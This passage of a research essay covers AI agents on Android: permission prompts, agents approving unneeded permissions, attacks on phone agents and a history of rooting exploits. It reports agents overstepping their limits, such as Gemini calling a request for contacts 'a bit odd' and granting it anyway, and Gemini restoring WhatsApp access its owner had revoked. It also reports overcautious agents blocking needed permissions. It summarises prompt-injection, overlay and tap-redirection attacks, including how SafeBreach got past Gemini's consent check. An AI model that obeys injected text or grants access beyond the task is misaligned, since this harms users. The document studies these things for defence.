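This is about half the share Wijesekera and colleagues found, but their study counted every use of protected data, including use by apps in the background. The later study looked at runtime prompts, which usually appear once, often when the user wants a feature to work. Its participants had also agreed to give a research app access to an accessibility service, so they may have been less cautious than most people.

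Cao and colleagues found signs that people think about runtime prompts. Participants refused 26.9% of the requests they hadn't expected, compared with 12.2% of those they had expected. They most often granted a permission because they wanted a feature that needed it, and few said they just wanted the prompt to go away. Many refused because they didn't use the feature or thought the app shouldn't need the permission.

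People refused 7.1% of requests that came with an explanation and 15.4% of those that didn't. The study recorded only whether an app gave an explanation, not whether it was true, and Cao and colleagues cite earlier research that found many false ones. A dishonest app might therefore get more permissions by inventing a good reason.

The study shows that runtime prompts stop some requests. Nobody judged which of the 36,000 requests were necessary, so we can't tell from it whether people refused the right ones.

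### More prompts, less attention

An app typically asks for a permission once, but an agent may need new permissions for each task. For their MiniScope simulation, Zhu and colleagues had a language model write three months of Gmail requests, roughly 500 in all, and modelled four types of user:

- One always chose "Always allow".
- One always chose "Allow once".
- One chose "Always allow" only for permissions to read.
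- A language model with security-minded instructions played the fourth.

The resulting confirmation rates of 18 to 60% amount to one to three prompts a day for a single service. Asking about each operation separately would have given the simulated user, played by a language model, four times as many prompts.

The simulation measures how often MiniScope would prompt users, but not how well they would answer, because no real person answered these prompts. MiniScope keeps its permissions fairly broad, partly to avoid prompt fatigue. For example, a permission to send Slack messages normally covers everyone in the workspace. MiniScope could limit it to a single recipient, but the extra prompts might lead people to approve everything without reading.

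Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But according to the blog Hyrax, people in an Anthropic test blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance didn't decline.

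Anthropic has an interest in this result, because automated review lets its agent work longer without interruption. Shell commands are also harder to read than a request to let the Clock app use the microphone. Still, people caught about a third as many dangerous commands late in a session as at the start, and there is no obvious reason why phone users would avoid the same decline.

People appear to pay more attention when a prompt covers something larger. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but approve nearly all of its individual actions. Some of those rejections are probably about the plan's quality, not its safety. Even so, the difference is a reason to ask once about a whole task, as Computer Control does when it starts a session.

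Some users stop answering prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports about agents and users' files, found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative.

Better wording can't fix every prompt. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an agent's action may not contain the information needed to judge it. A request to send a message to a colleague looks harmless unless the user knows that the agent has just read a stranger's instructions to send it.

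Refusing one request may not be enough either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for another way after a refusal. This is useful if the user objected only to one permission, but if they objected to the action itself, the agent may still carry it out.

### Phone agents that answer for the user

An agent that operates the phone's own screen can tap "Allow" itself, which would spare the user the interruption. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* tested how well agents decide whether to allow a permission. It inserted an Android-style permission prompt at the third step of each of 67 ordinary tasks in five apps (Calendar, Clock, Contacts, Zoom and a music player called PiMusic). It ran every task with four different prompts and four models, for 1,072 trials in total.

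Only one of the four prompts was for a permission the task needed. When the user wanted a morning alarm, for example, Clock needed permission to show notifications. The other prompts were for access to the user's location to update time zones, contacts to share alarms with friends, and the microphone to let the user stop an alarm by voice. Setting an alarm doesn't require these features, even if they're real, so the right response to those prompts was to refuse or leave the decision to the user. Three outside experts who hadn't seen the models' answers largely agreed with the researchers about which permissions were necessary.

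The researchers first gave the agents no guidance on permissions. They then tried a short instruction to ask whether the current task required the permission, and a structured one. The structured instruction told the agent to identify the task and the permission, decide whether the permission was strictly necessary, and refuse it if not. The table shows how often each agent tapped "Allow":

| Model | Needed, no guidance | Unneeded, no guidance | Needed, short | Unneeded, short | Needed, structured | Unneeded, structured |
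|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 69.2% | 94.0% | 22.7% | 31.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 95.5% | 56.1% | 92.6% | 18.2% | 52.9% | 1.5% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 74.2% | 26.8% | 68.2% | 15.7% | 27.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5 | 67.6% | 25.6% | 34.9% | 2.6% | 16.2% | 0.0% |

Without guidance, even the most cautious model granted a quarter of the unneeded permissions. GPT-5 also refused many needed ones, and let Zoom use the microphone in only 20% of its video-meeting trials. The structured instruction nearly eliminated unneeded grants, but the agents then blocked between about half and five sixths of the permissions their tasks needed, so they were safe partly because they often couldn't finish the job. The short instruction worked fairly well for Gemini and Qwen, although Gemini still granted more than a fifth of the unneeded permissions.

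Two further experiments suggest what the agents based their decisions on. In the first, the researchers changed only the name of the app making the request. During a calendar task, the agents granted an unneeded permission in 26 of 32 trials when Calendar asked for it, and in none of 32 when PiMusic did. The paper calls this a bias, but it's partly reasonable, since a music app has no obvious reason to request a permission during a calendar task. During a music task, the agents granted Calendar's request in 9 of 32 trials and PiMusic's in 12, so they didn't simply trust Calendar more.

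The second experiment kept the prompt the same and changed the task. The Calendar app asked for the user's contacts, supposedly to let the user share playlists. The four agents together granted the request in 6 of 41 trials during a music task and in 43 of 56 during a calendar task. They seem to have judged whether the app fitted the task more than whether the task needed the permission.

This is a poor test of necessity, because the apps that ask for too much are often the ones the user is working with. It could also help an attacker, who can name a malicious app "Calendar". Doubao's phone assistant has already mistaken a fake WeChat for the real one.

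The visible reasoning of some models suggests that they treated the prompt as an obstacle. While adding a classroom number to a calendar event, Gemini called the request for access to contacts "a bit odd", then granted it to proceed. The paper uses such traces only as illustrations, because they may not reflect how a model reached its decision.

The researchers also tried other instructions on eight calendar tasks. After seeing worked examples, Gemini granted all eight needed permissions and no unneeded ones, but one example was almost identical to the needed request in the test. They also had a model act as a separate verifier that judged only whether the task required the permission. The verifier approved no unneeded permissions, but it approved at most two of the eight needed ones, whichever model was used. Its instructions told it to refuse whenever it was uncertain, so these results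 show the effect of a very strict verifier and don't rule out separate verifiers in general.

All four models now have newer successors, which may do better. The prompts were synthetic, and the study used only one agent framework. The agents also had no way to ask the user a question. A commercial assistant could pass difficult cases to the user, although that would bring back some of the interruptions.

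### Predicting what the user would say

Software could also learn a user's preferences and answer prompts for them. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people to imagine training a personal assistant. For each piece of data the assistant wanted, such as a passport number for a travel booking, participants could always share it, never share it, or decide now and be asked again next time. A quarter of the scenarios included data that the task didn't need.

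The participants' choices were imperfect examples to learn from. No participant made the right choice about every piece of data, and only 18.7% did so for at least 90% of it. Participants shared too much far more often than too little. When they wrongly believed that the task needed a piece of data, they shared it about 78% of the time. They were more careful with sensitive data, sometimes too careful, and withheld their social security number in 46.3% of cases where the task needed it.

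Wu and colleagues then built a predictor that combined a participant's earlier choices with those of similar people. It predicted 85.1% of choices correctly, but it would have shared 15.2% of the data that participants wanted to withhold. Limiting it to confident predictions raised its accuracy to 94.4%, but these covered only about a quarter of the requests, so the user would still have to answer the rest.

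These figures make the task look easier than it is. About 69% of the choices in the dataset were to share, so a program that approved every request would have been right 69% of the time. Without any record of a participant's earlier choices, the predictor was right 66.9% of the time. The dataset also included only "always" and "never" answers, so the predictor was not tested on the more than half of cases in which participants wanted the assistant to ask again.

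A predictor may also learn to repeat users' bad decisions, because it counts as correct whenever it matches what the user chose. *Let the Agent Do It?* found that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to finish work. If a tired user has approved 50 prompts without reading them, a program that learns from those approvals will make the same mistakes faster.

Some companies have automated the review without trying to predict what each user would want. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) evaluated five commercial agents and found that the only alternative to repeated prompts was often review by another language model, over which users had little or no control. Anthropic's test suggests that this could work well against plainly dangerous actions. It's less suitable for privacy choices on which reasonable people differ, because the reviewing model has no information about the user's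 own preferences.

### Keeping agents away from the permission screen

Computer Control reportedly keeps Android's permission prompts off the assistant's virtual display, probably because a tap on "Allow" is supposed to be the user's consent. If an assistant could make that tap, Android would record the assistant's guess as the user's decision, and the app could keep the permission long after the task had ended. An attacker could also use prompt injection to get the assistant to approve a permission.

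Unlike the structured instruction, the block doesn't require the model to distinguish needed permissions from unneeded ones. It leaves that to a person.

The user may not be well placed to decide, though. Runtime prompts rely on the user having just pressed a button that explains the request. If an assistant pressed the button on a virtual display while the user was doing something else, the request may surprise them. Cao and colleagues' findings suggest the user would then be more likely to refuse, even if the task needed the permission. The assistant could explain the request, but an assistant that has been misled might give a convincing but false explanation.

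The block also covers only Android's own permission prompts. Apps show many other prompts themselves, such as whether to upload an address book or share an album with a group. Android handles these as ordinary buttons, so an assistant can press them. The assistant can also use an app that already has a permission. If the user gave a messaging app access to contacts years ago, no new prompt appears when the assistant uses that access through the app.

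Agents that use an accessibility service or the debugging connection can operate the phone's own screen, where the block on the virtual display doesn't apply. The findings about agents that answer their own permission prompts matter most for these agents.

In Android's code from March 2026, the prompt that starts a Computer Control session let the user choose "Always allow", after which Android would start later sessions without asking. Someone tired of prompts is likely to choose that option, and a new task can then start under consent they gave weeks earlier with another task in mind.

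### A study that could settle the question

No published study has followed ordinary people for weeks while an agent worked on their phones and measured whether they, or software acting for them, refused the right requests. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) comes closest. It compares approving each action, automated review, and rules that people write in advance for actions such as spending, sending and deleting. Its participants don't work in software, and it measures how often each method blocks excessive actions and whether the agent can still do what the user asked. But the agent is simulated and is made to exceed the user's request.

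A decisive study would randomly assign several hundred people to one of four arrangements for at least two months. The user would answer every prompt in the first, the agent in the second, and a separate reviewer in the third. In the fourth, rules written in advance would settle most cases and leave the rest to the user. The agents would use current models and do the participants' real tasks. Most prompts would arise naturally, but the researchers would occasionally add a request the task didn't need, and granting it would expose only fake data.

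These added requests would have to be rare. A person who knows that every fifth prompt is a trap will read them all, whereas real attacks may come after hundreds of harmless prompts. If participants got two prompts a day for 60 days and one in every 20 was an added request, each would see only six added requests, which is why the study would need so many people.

The researchers would need to report how many unneeded requests people approved, how many needed ones they refused, and how both changed over time. If people still refused most unneeded requests in the second month, and their agents could still finish their tasks, consent would effectively limit agents. If people approved nearly everything by then, as the coding results suggest they might, prompts would do little more than record who was responsible. The limits would then have to come from permissions that the agent can't obtain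 at all.

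## The harm an agent can do within its permissions

Even a user who answers every prompt well has to grant the permissions a task needs, and an agent that is allowed to send texts can send the wrong one. People who think agents are too unlike apps for this model to work expect most of the harm to come from actions the agent's permissions allow, which an attacker can exploit without escaping the sandbox. Published attacks on phone agents give this view considerable support. None of the attacks below used a kernel flaw, and in most of them Android's checks worked as Google intended.

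These are researchers' demonstrations, so they show what can go wrong and say little about how often it does.

### Taps that land on the wrong app

An agent takes several seconds to act on what it sees, so its tap can land on something that has since appeared, such as an incoming call. Qian and colleagues also showed that a malicious app can cause this deliberately. In one of their examples, a user asks the agent to write a note. A shopping app comes to the front while the agent is still deciding, and the tap meant for "new note" lands on "purchase".

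Researchers tried to make six open-source agents carry out 15 operations, including sending a text, installing an app, sharing a photo and deleting files. Redirecting a single tap worked every time. Longer operations sometimes failed, but two agents carried out all 15 and none carried out fewer than ten. Two of the operations were taps on "Allow" in Android's own permission prompts.

Android's layers worked as designed here. The sandbox kept the malicious app, which held no dangerous permissions, away from the shopping app's data. But Android lets one app open another, as when a link in a chat opens the browser, and it delivers a tap to whichever app is at that point on the screen. The shopping app received what looked like an ordinary tap and placed the order under its own UID. Nothing checked that the app receiving the tap was the one the agent had observed.

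Malware screening didn't help either, because the harm came from the app's timing and not from harmful code. None of the 67 malware scanners on VirusTotal flagged the app. Safety measures that make an agent reason for longer can even help the attacker by lengthening the gap before the agent acts.

Qian and colleagues call for new defences but don't test one. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) tests one on a Linux desktop, where the gap averaged 6.5 seconds over ten tasks. Just before each click, Xu's software compares the screen and the list of open windows with what the agent saw, and cancels the click if they differ. The check took less than a tenth of a second and stopped all 180 trials of two attacks that put another window in the way. Without the check, only 75 of 180 matching trials redirected a click, so many of the attacks it stopped would have failed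 anyway. The check stopped almost none of the trials of a third attack, which altered a web page without changing its appearance.

The notes and shopping apps look different, so a check like this should catch that swap on a phone. It would still leave a short gap between the check and the tap. Android could close that gap if agents specified the window each tap was meant for and the system dropped any tap that would land elsewhere.

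### Fake buttons and impostor apps

Swapping apps is only one way to mislead an agent that works through the screen. In *From Assistants to Adversaries*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried 11 kinds of attack on nine phone agents, five of them research frameworks and four of them commercial assistants that the paper doesn't name. The attacker controlled a harmless-looking app on the same phone, and in some attacks the user had given that app permission to draw over other apps. On average, 6.3 of the 11 kinds worked on each agent.

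Placing an invisible window over a button worked on seven of the nine agents, and so did showing a pop-up just before a tap. Android was again working as designed, because the user had allowed the app to draw over other apps. The agents didn't check which window would receive their tap.

The commercial assistants were harder to mislead with words. They obeyed none of Wu and colleagues' harmful instructions, whereas the frameworks obeyed between five and nine out of ten. Wu and colleagues suggest that the assistants rely more on fixed scripts and less on the model's reasoning. But all four opened an impostor in place of a real app. They identified apps by internal name, or by a link that any app can claim to handle, without checking who had signed the app. Three of them also wrote private details, such as the user's instructions, to the phone's system log.

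Wu and colleagues then modified one framework, Mobile-Agent-v2. The new version tied each action to a particular element on the screen, compared on-screen text more strictly with the user's instruction, and looked at the screen again before acting. The table shows how many of ten attacks succeeded before and after the change:

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions in the request | 5 | 1 |
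| Malformed text in the request | 2 | 0 |
| Fake buttons | 9 | 2 |
| Fake app icons | 10 | 0 |
| Instructions in on-screen text | 10 | 2 |
| Invisible window over a button | 10 | 0 |
| Pop-up just before a tap | 10 | 0 |

The new checks stopped the attacks that covered a button or changed the screen at the last moment. Attacks that depend on how the model interprets what it reads succeeded less often but still sometimes worked. Wu and colleagues ran each attack only ten times and didn't adapt the attacks to the new defence, although a real attacker would. They also don't report whether the modified agent still completed ordinary tasks. They used GPT-4o for all the frameworks, and newer models may resist some of these attacks better.

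### Messages that steered Gemini

The attacks described so far needed a malicious app on the phone. *Gemini's Secret Affair*, published by the security company SafeBreach in June 2026, describes one that needed only a message. Text in a WhatsApp, Slack or SMS notification could steer Gemini when a user asked the voice assistant to read out notifications. Gemini could then attribute an invented message to one of the user's real contacts, open smart windows in the user's home, start a video stream from the phone, save false information to its long-term memory, or schedule a task that repeated every day.

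Google had already added a defence against such attacks after SafeBreach used calendar invitations to similar effect. The defence blocked every attempt with the older method. SafeBreach researcher Or Yair inferred that it checked whether the user's last reply made sense as consent to the action. Yair got past it by making the conversation the check examined differ from the one the user heard. The user said "yes" to what sounded like a harmless question, and the check counted that as approval of a different action. SafeBreach demonstrated each of these effects but gives no success rate.

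SafeBreach reported the problem in August 2025, and Google confirmed in November, months before publication, that an improved classifier, a program that flags suspicious text, had stopped it. *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* (Jungco, 2026) reports that Google made the change on its servers, so users had nothing to install, and that researchers found no sign of real attacks. But a classifier has to assess each new text, and an attacker can keep rewording. SafeBreach argues that such fixes aren't enough while one model takes in both its real instructions and outside text.

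Android's permission for reading notifications worked as designed. The user had granted it to the Google app, and WhatsApp was allowed to show notifications. Android could identify which app had posted the text, but it had no way to mark the words as a stranger's once Gemini had read them. The consent check failed because it relied on a conversation that the attacker could influence. If Android itself had shown a dialog asking "Open the windows?", the user would at least have known what they were being asked.

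### Texts from a locked phone

Another Gemini flaw, which became public in 2026, let a person holding someone else's locked Android 16 phone get Gemini to send SMS and WhatsApp messages without entering the PIN or using prompt injection. Google's *How your Gemini mobile app can help when your phone is locked* describes a setting that lets users decide whether Gemini may make calls and send texts while the phone is locked. According to Gizchina's *Android Lockscreen Bug Lets Gemini Send Texts Without Your PIN* (2026), the flaw worked even if the owner had withdrawn Gemini's access to the Messages app. It could also restore access to WhatsApp that the owner had turned off.

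Bitdefender reports that a security researcher reproduced the problem in May on a fully updated Pixel 6a, but nobody has published a success rate. Clubic's *Android : un bogue de l’écran verrouillé permettait à Gemini d’envoyer des SMS* (2026) reports that Google confirmed the bug in July and planned to release a fix that week. Until the fix arrived, owners could protect themselves by turning off Gemini on the lock screen.

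In this case Android prompted for the PIN, but the person holding the phone could get past the prompt, and the assistant sent the message anyway. The kernel didn't block the request because the assistant had permission to send texts, and the kernel doesn't check whether the right person is holding the phone.

A sturdier design would put the check where the message leaves the phone. The component that sends the message could block it unless Android confirmed that the owner had unlocked the phone, much as secure hardware blocks the use of some keys without a PIN. The restored WhatsApp access points to a separate fault, since an assistant should never be able to give itself back a permission that the user has revoked.

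### What confirmations achieve

Google's *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, a guide for Android developers, recommends that apps always ask the user before a language model deletes data, buys something, sends a message or changes an important setting. The guide gives no figures for how much this helps.

Qian and colleagues measured something close to it, with the agent answering the dialog instead of the user. They redirected agents to a dialog that asked whether to delete all the selected files. The agents confirmed the deletion in only 1 of 60 trials when nothing on the earlier screen had prepared them for it, and in 34 of 60 when the malicious app had first made a deletion seem like part of the task. Only one of the six agents went from 0% to 100%, the increase given in the paper's summary. With the same preparation, the others confirmed in three to eight of ten trials.

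A dialog therefore stops an agent that has ended up in the wrong place by accident, but it is much weaker against an attacker who has prepared the agent for the dialog. A person who had asked for a note would probably notice a question about deleting files, but only if they saw the real question, which Gemini's users in the SafeBreach attack did not.

Seven of the 15 operations that Qian and colleagues tested, including sending a text and starting a VPN, took one tap with no further confirmation. App developers left those dialogs out because a person who taps "Send" has usually just read the message, but that doesn't hold when a redirected agent makes the tap. Android could ask for confirmation whenever an agent taps, but frequent prompts make people less attentive. Leaving the final payment to the user, as Gemini does, is easier to sustain because purchases are far less common than messages.

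### Named apps and narrow functions

Qian and colleagues found that restricting an agent to a list of apps made their attack more reliable. The restriction did not block taps that landed in the wrong app, but it changed what the agent did afterwards. The agent treated the unexpected app as an error and went straight back to the malicious one, where the attack could continue.

Android can enforce a list of allowed apps more effectively. In Computer Control's strict mode, only the session's target apps can open on the virtual display. The malicious notes app could reach the shopping app only if the user had approved both for the same session. Qian and colleagues didn't test Computer Control, so this is a prediction from its design. A list wouldn't prevent a tap on the wrong button within an approved app.

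An agent that calls narrow functions can't make a stray tap, because it never touches the screen. The advice in Google's guide is to offer tools that do one thing, such as reading a particular kind of setting, instead of tools that can run any shell command. The guide also says the receiving service should check each request, rather than letting the model decide what it is allowed to do. The test of CSAgent is still the best available measurement of controls this fine. CSAgent stopped nearly all attacks on one benchmark, but it also kept many tasks from being finished.

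A narrow function can still carry the wrong content. Ahn and Lee (2026), in *From Observations to Authorized Actions*, point out that AppFunctions identifies the app making a call but not where the content of the call came from. If an agent sends a message, the receiving app can't tell whether the user dictated it or the agent copied it from an advertisement. They argue that an action $a$ should have to pass two separate tests:

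$$\text{Allow}(a) = \text{SourceEligible}(a) \land \text{TaskAuthorized}(a)$$

The first test is whether the content came from an acceptable source, and the second is whether the user authorized this action. An agent about to send a photo from an approved website to the wrong person passes the first test but fails the second. It fails only the first if it is about to send the intended recipient a file from a hostile page.

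To try the first test, Ahn and Lee modified Android to record which apps an agent had recently read. Their monitor withheld any message if an untrusted app was on that record. It blocked every attack message they selected for the experiment. It also withheld harmless messages that the agent tried to send after reading untrusted content, and the record from one task carried over into a later, unrelated task.

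Recording only which app content came from is also too coarse for web pages. When an app displayed a web page, the accessibility data that Ahn and Lee inspected included the app's name but not the site's. An advertisement inside a trusted news app would therefore count as coming from the news app. Ahn and Lee built a second prototype with a modified browser that identifies the site, but the agent never chose content from a forbidden site in 24 trials, so the trials don't show how well the prototype would stop an agent that did.

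### What better scoping would fix

Narrower permissions would have prevented much of the damage in the SafeBreach attack. Reading out notifications doesn't require control of the windows, the camera or Gemini's long-term memory, so a permission tied to that task would have excluded them. Narrower permissions would also stop impostor apps if each permission specified the app's signing key, and limiting the agent to an enforced list of apps would stop redirected taps in any app not on the list.

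It wouldn't have fixed the lock-screen flaw, which undid the owner's restrictions and needed a repair to the code. It also doesn't help when the attack uses the same permission as the task. An agent with permission to reply to a message can send the wrong reply, and one with permission to press "purchase" can press it on a page that has changed since the agent last looked. These cases need checks on the content of the action and on the state of the screen at the moment of the tap, which Android's permissions don't cover.

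An agent can do harm just by passing on a false message. In one SafeBreach demonstration, Gemini read out a fake message in which the user's manager asked the user to put research documents in a shared folder. Gemini needed only permission to read notifications, because the user would have moved the documents. Removing that permission would have prevented the attack, but it would also have stopped Gemini from reading out real messages.

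## Rooting and kernel attacks on Android since 2010

None of the published attacks on phone agents needed a kernel flaw. The claim that permission schemes fail once the kernel is compromised is about a different attacker, one who breaks Android itself. Phone owners, criminals, spyware companies and police forces have all broken Android since 2010, though not always through the kernel. Individual methods reached anywhere from a few dozen phones to hundreds of thousands.

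### The root tools of 2010 to 2012

Hobbyists wrote the first root tools so that people could modify their own phones. Smalley and Craig examined seven of them. Four attacked system programs that ran as root:

- Exploid attacked the program that responds when hardware is connected.
- GingerBreak attacked the program that manages memory cards.
- Zimperlich attacked the zygote, the process from which Android starts every app.
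- RageAgainstTheCage attacked the phone's end of the debugging connection.

The other three relied on flaws in the kernel. KillingInTheNameOf and psneuter used flaws in the code through which Android programs share memory, and Mempodroid used a flaw in how Linux protected the memory of other processes. All three tools got an ordinary process running as root but didn't take over the kernel itself.

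Criminals soon reused the tools. In March 2011, Google learned that more than 50 apps in its store contained DroidDream, malware that gained root with Exploid and RageAgainstTheCage and could then install further software. Both tools had been public since the previous summer. Google wrote that phones with Android 2.2.2 or later were safe, but many phones still ran older versions. Google deleted the apps from users' phones remotely and sent an update to undo the damage. It fixed the GingerBreak flaw in Android 2.3.4 that spring, and malware called GingerMaster was exploiting the flaw by August.

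Smalley and Craig tested all seven tools against SE Android, their version of Android with SELinux. They wrote its policy before reading about any of these attacks, so they hadn't tailored the policy to them.

GingerBreak failed almost immediately because the SELinux policy stopped it from gathering information about its target. Smalley and Craig wanted to know whether a better tool would have succeeded, so each time the policy blocked a step, they added an exception and let GingerBreak continue. The policy blocked several more steps, including the one that contacted the vulnerable program. With these exceptions in place, GingerBreak got a shell with root's UID, but SELinux still prevented the shell from using root's powers.

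Zimperlich and RageAgainstTheCage also gained root's UID but not its privileges, and SELinux blocked Exploid and KillingInTheNameOf. It didn't stop psneuter from tampering with the shared memory, but the resulting shell stayed confined. Mempodroid took over a small system program, again without gaining any privileges, and failed completely after Smalley and Craig wrote rules for that program.

None of the seven tools got full control. This is a strong result, even though the developers of SE Android ran the test. But it applies only to attackers who want a root process, because attackers who run their own code in the kernel can switch SELinux off. Phones of the time also lacked this protection, because Android didn't enforce SELinux until late 2013.

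### Attacks move to the kernel

Once running under root's UID gave attackers less access, they had more reason to attack the kernel, and researchers found more flaws there. In a 2016 talk, *Android: protecting the kernel*, Google's Jeff Vander Stoep put the kernel's share of reported Android security flaws at 4% in 2014 and 39% in 2016. Sami Tolvanen, also of Google, wrote in *Hardening the Kernel in Android Oreo* (2017) that more than a third of the flaws found in 2016 were in the kernel. Part of the rise is probably because people were searching harder, since in 2015 Google began paying outside researchers for Android flaws.

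In June 2014, George Hotz, a hacker known for unlocking the iPhone, released Towelroot, which let owners take over their device's kernel by pressing a button. It used a flaw, publicly listed as CVE-2014-3153, in the system call that makes one part of a program wait for another. Any app could use the same flaw to take over the kernel, and Android couldn't simply block the call because apps need it to run properly.

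Linux developers had fixed the flaw earlier that month, but phones stayed vulnerable until their makers shipped a new kernel, and many makers never did. In 2016, Andrew Brandt of the security company Blue Coat reported that criminals were using Towelroot's code to install ransomware on Android 4 devices. The attack came through a malicious advertisement and didn't require victims to tap anything.

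PingPongRoot, released in 2015 by the Chinese research group Keen Team, used CVE-2015-3636 in the kernel's networking code. It worked on many models, including Samsung's new Galaxy S6. Linux developers fixed the flaw in May 2015, and Google delivered the fix to its Nexus phones in September, in one of its first monthly security bulletins. Other phones got it later. The security company Trend Micro reported in June 2016 that Godless, a malware family that used the Towelroot and PingPongRoot flaws, had infected more than 850,000 devices.

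Fixes could also reach Android late because nobody recognized them as security fixes. Linux developers fixed CVE-2015-1805 in April 2014 as an ordinary bug, and it got a CVE number only in February 2015. In February 2016, researchers told Google that attackers could exploit it on Android. Google planned to include the fix in a regular monthly update, but by March a public rooting app was already using the flaw. Google then had to issue an emergency patch, almost two years after the Linux fix.

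Dirty COW (CVE-2016-5195) was a flaw in how the Linux kernel managed memory, and it affected far more than phones. It had been in Linux since 2007 and let a program change files that it was only allowed to read, including system files. Linux developers fixed it in October 2016. Google offered phone makers the fix in November and made it part of the required patch level in December.

Trend Micro's *ZNIU* (2017) described the first Android malware to exploit Dirty COW, a Linux kernel flaw fixed nearly a year earlier. The company found over 1,200 malicious apps and more than 5,000 victims, mostly in China and India. The malware made fraudulent payments by text message. An AI agent with permission to send texts could do the same without exploiting a kernel flaw.

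### Rooting as a business

By 2015, several companies offered free apps that rooted a phone with one tap. Each app had to include working attacks for hundreds of phone models, and a criminal who extracted those attacks could use them to root phones without their owners' consent.

Zhang, She and Qian (2015) examined this risk in *Android Root and its Providers*. Rooting providers tried to protect their attack code, but the protection had serious weaknesses. The researchers extracted more than 160 attack programs from one large provider, in more than 50 families, which was more than they could find in public sources. At least ten of the programs exploited device drivers in ways nobody had reported. Mobile antivirus software detected few of the programs.

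The provider had written 89 versions of its attack on the Towelroot flaw alone, to cover different phones and Android versions. Android's variety made attacks laborious, because code for one phone often failed on another. But a company with enough engineers could overcome this problem, and anyone who copied its work would benefit without the same effort.

### Fixes that took years to reach phones

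An automated testing system reported CVE-2019-2215, a flaw in the Binder driver, in November 2017. Developers fixed it in Linux and in some of Android's kernels in early 2018, but Google's security bulletins didn't mention it, so many phones already on sale, including Google's Pixel 1 and Pixel 2, still had it.

In *Bad Binder* (2019), Maddie Stone of Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown flaws, described how the team rediscovered the flaw. Project Zero had received information that NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company, was using or selling an attack on Android, and the details matched this flaw. NSO denied involvement. Any app could reach the flaw, as could the heavily restricted processes in which Chrome displays web pages. Google published the Android fix in October 2019, about 20 months after the Linux fix.

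Trend Micro later found three apps in Google's store that had used the flaw to steal data, and linked them to an espionage group called SideWinder. One had apparently been active since March 2019, before Google knew of any attacks.

A similar delay left phones with MediaTek chips exposed. In April 2019, a developer on the XDA forum published a tool that rooted these phones through a flaw in a MediaTek driver. MediaTek had a fix ready in May, but many phone makers didn't install it, and the flaw didn't appear in Google's bulletin until March 2020. For most of a year, the public tool could give an app root on millions of inexpensive phones.

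Google has since shortened part of this path. On phones that launched with Android 12 and a recent kernel, Google builds the core of the kernel, and chip makers add their drivers as separate modules. Makers of these phones therefore no longer have to merge a Binder fix into their own kernels, although they still have to ship the update. Driver fixes still depend on the chip makers.

### Graphics drivers

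Many recent attacks have used the driver for the graphics processor. Apps need this driver to draw on the screen, so Android can't block their access to it, and the driver is large and runs in the kernel. Most Android phones use a driver from either Arm (for its Mali processors) or Qualcomm (for Adreno), so an attack on one of them can work on many models.

The fixes also pass through more companies before they reach users. Arm fixed CVE-2022-22706, a flaw in its Mali driver, in January 2022. That December, Google found attackers combining it with several other flaws to install spyware on the phones of people using Samsung's browser in the United Arab Emirates. The latest software for Samsung's phones still lacked Arm's fix at the time.

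Graphics code can also make kernel attacks confusing to count, because only part of it runs in the kernel. The rest is in libraries that run inside ordinary processes. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's review of the flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, describes an attack that used both parts. A flaw in Qualcomm's library, CVE-2025-27038, let the attackers run code in Chrome's graphics process. They then needed CVE-2023-33106, a flaw in Qualcomm's kernel driver.

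### Spyware and phone-unlocking companies

In August 2024, Google fixed CVE-2024-36971, a flaw in the kernel's handling of network routes, and said there were signs of "limited, targeted exploitation". Google did not name the attackers or the victims, which is usual for such notices.

Amnesty International's *"A Digital Prison"* (2024) reported that Serbian authorities had unlocked the phones of journalists and activists with data extraction tools from the Israeli company Cellebrite, and in some cases had then installed spyware. Traces on one activist's phone led Google's researchers to CVE-2024-43047, a flaw in a Qualcomm driver for the chip that processes sound and other signals. Qualcomm released a fix in October 2024, and Google included it in its November bulletin.

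Amnesty described a second attack in February 2025. On December 25, 2024, Serbian police had used a Cellebrite product to unlock a student protester's Samsung Galaxy A32 through its USB port. The attack involved three flaws in the kernel's drivers for USB cameras, sound devices and input devices such as keyboards. Google delivered the fixes in its February, March and April 2025 bulletins. Cellebrite said it had stopped some Serbian customers from using its products.

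Android has since made the USB port harder to attack, but only for users who turn on Advanced Protection, a set of stricter settings. The Hacker News' *Google Fixes Android Video Decoder and IMS Flaws That Could Allow RCE* (2026) reports that the December 2026 release adds USB protection to these settings.

In September 2025, Google warned of limited, targeted attacks on CVE-2025-38352, a flaw in the kernel's timers. Attackers have exploited at least six flaws in the kernel or its drivers since August 2024, including this one and three used in the attack on the student's phone.

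| Year of first known attack or tool | Flaw or tool | Component | Known users | How long phones stayed exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Exploid, RageAgainstTheCage | System programs running as root | Phone owners, DroidDream | At least seven months |
| 2011 | GingerBreak | Memory card manager | Phone owners, GingerMaster | At least four months on phones without Android 2.3.4 |
| 2014 | Towelroot | Kernel, waiting between threads | Phone owners, ransomware, Godless | Two years or more on some phones |
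| 2015 | PingPongRoot | Kernel, networking | Phone owners, Godless | Four months on Nexus phones, over a year on others |
| 2016 | Dirty COW | Kernel, memory management | ZNIU malware | Nearly a year on some phones |
| 2019 | CVE-2019-2215 | Kernel, Binder | SideWinder, reportedly NSO's customers | About 20 months after the Linux fix |
| 2022 | CVE-2022-22706 | Mali graphics driver | Spyware users in the UAE | At least 11 months after Arm's fix |
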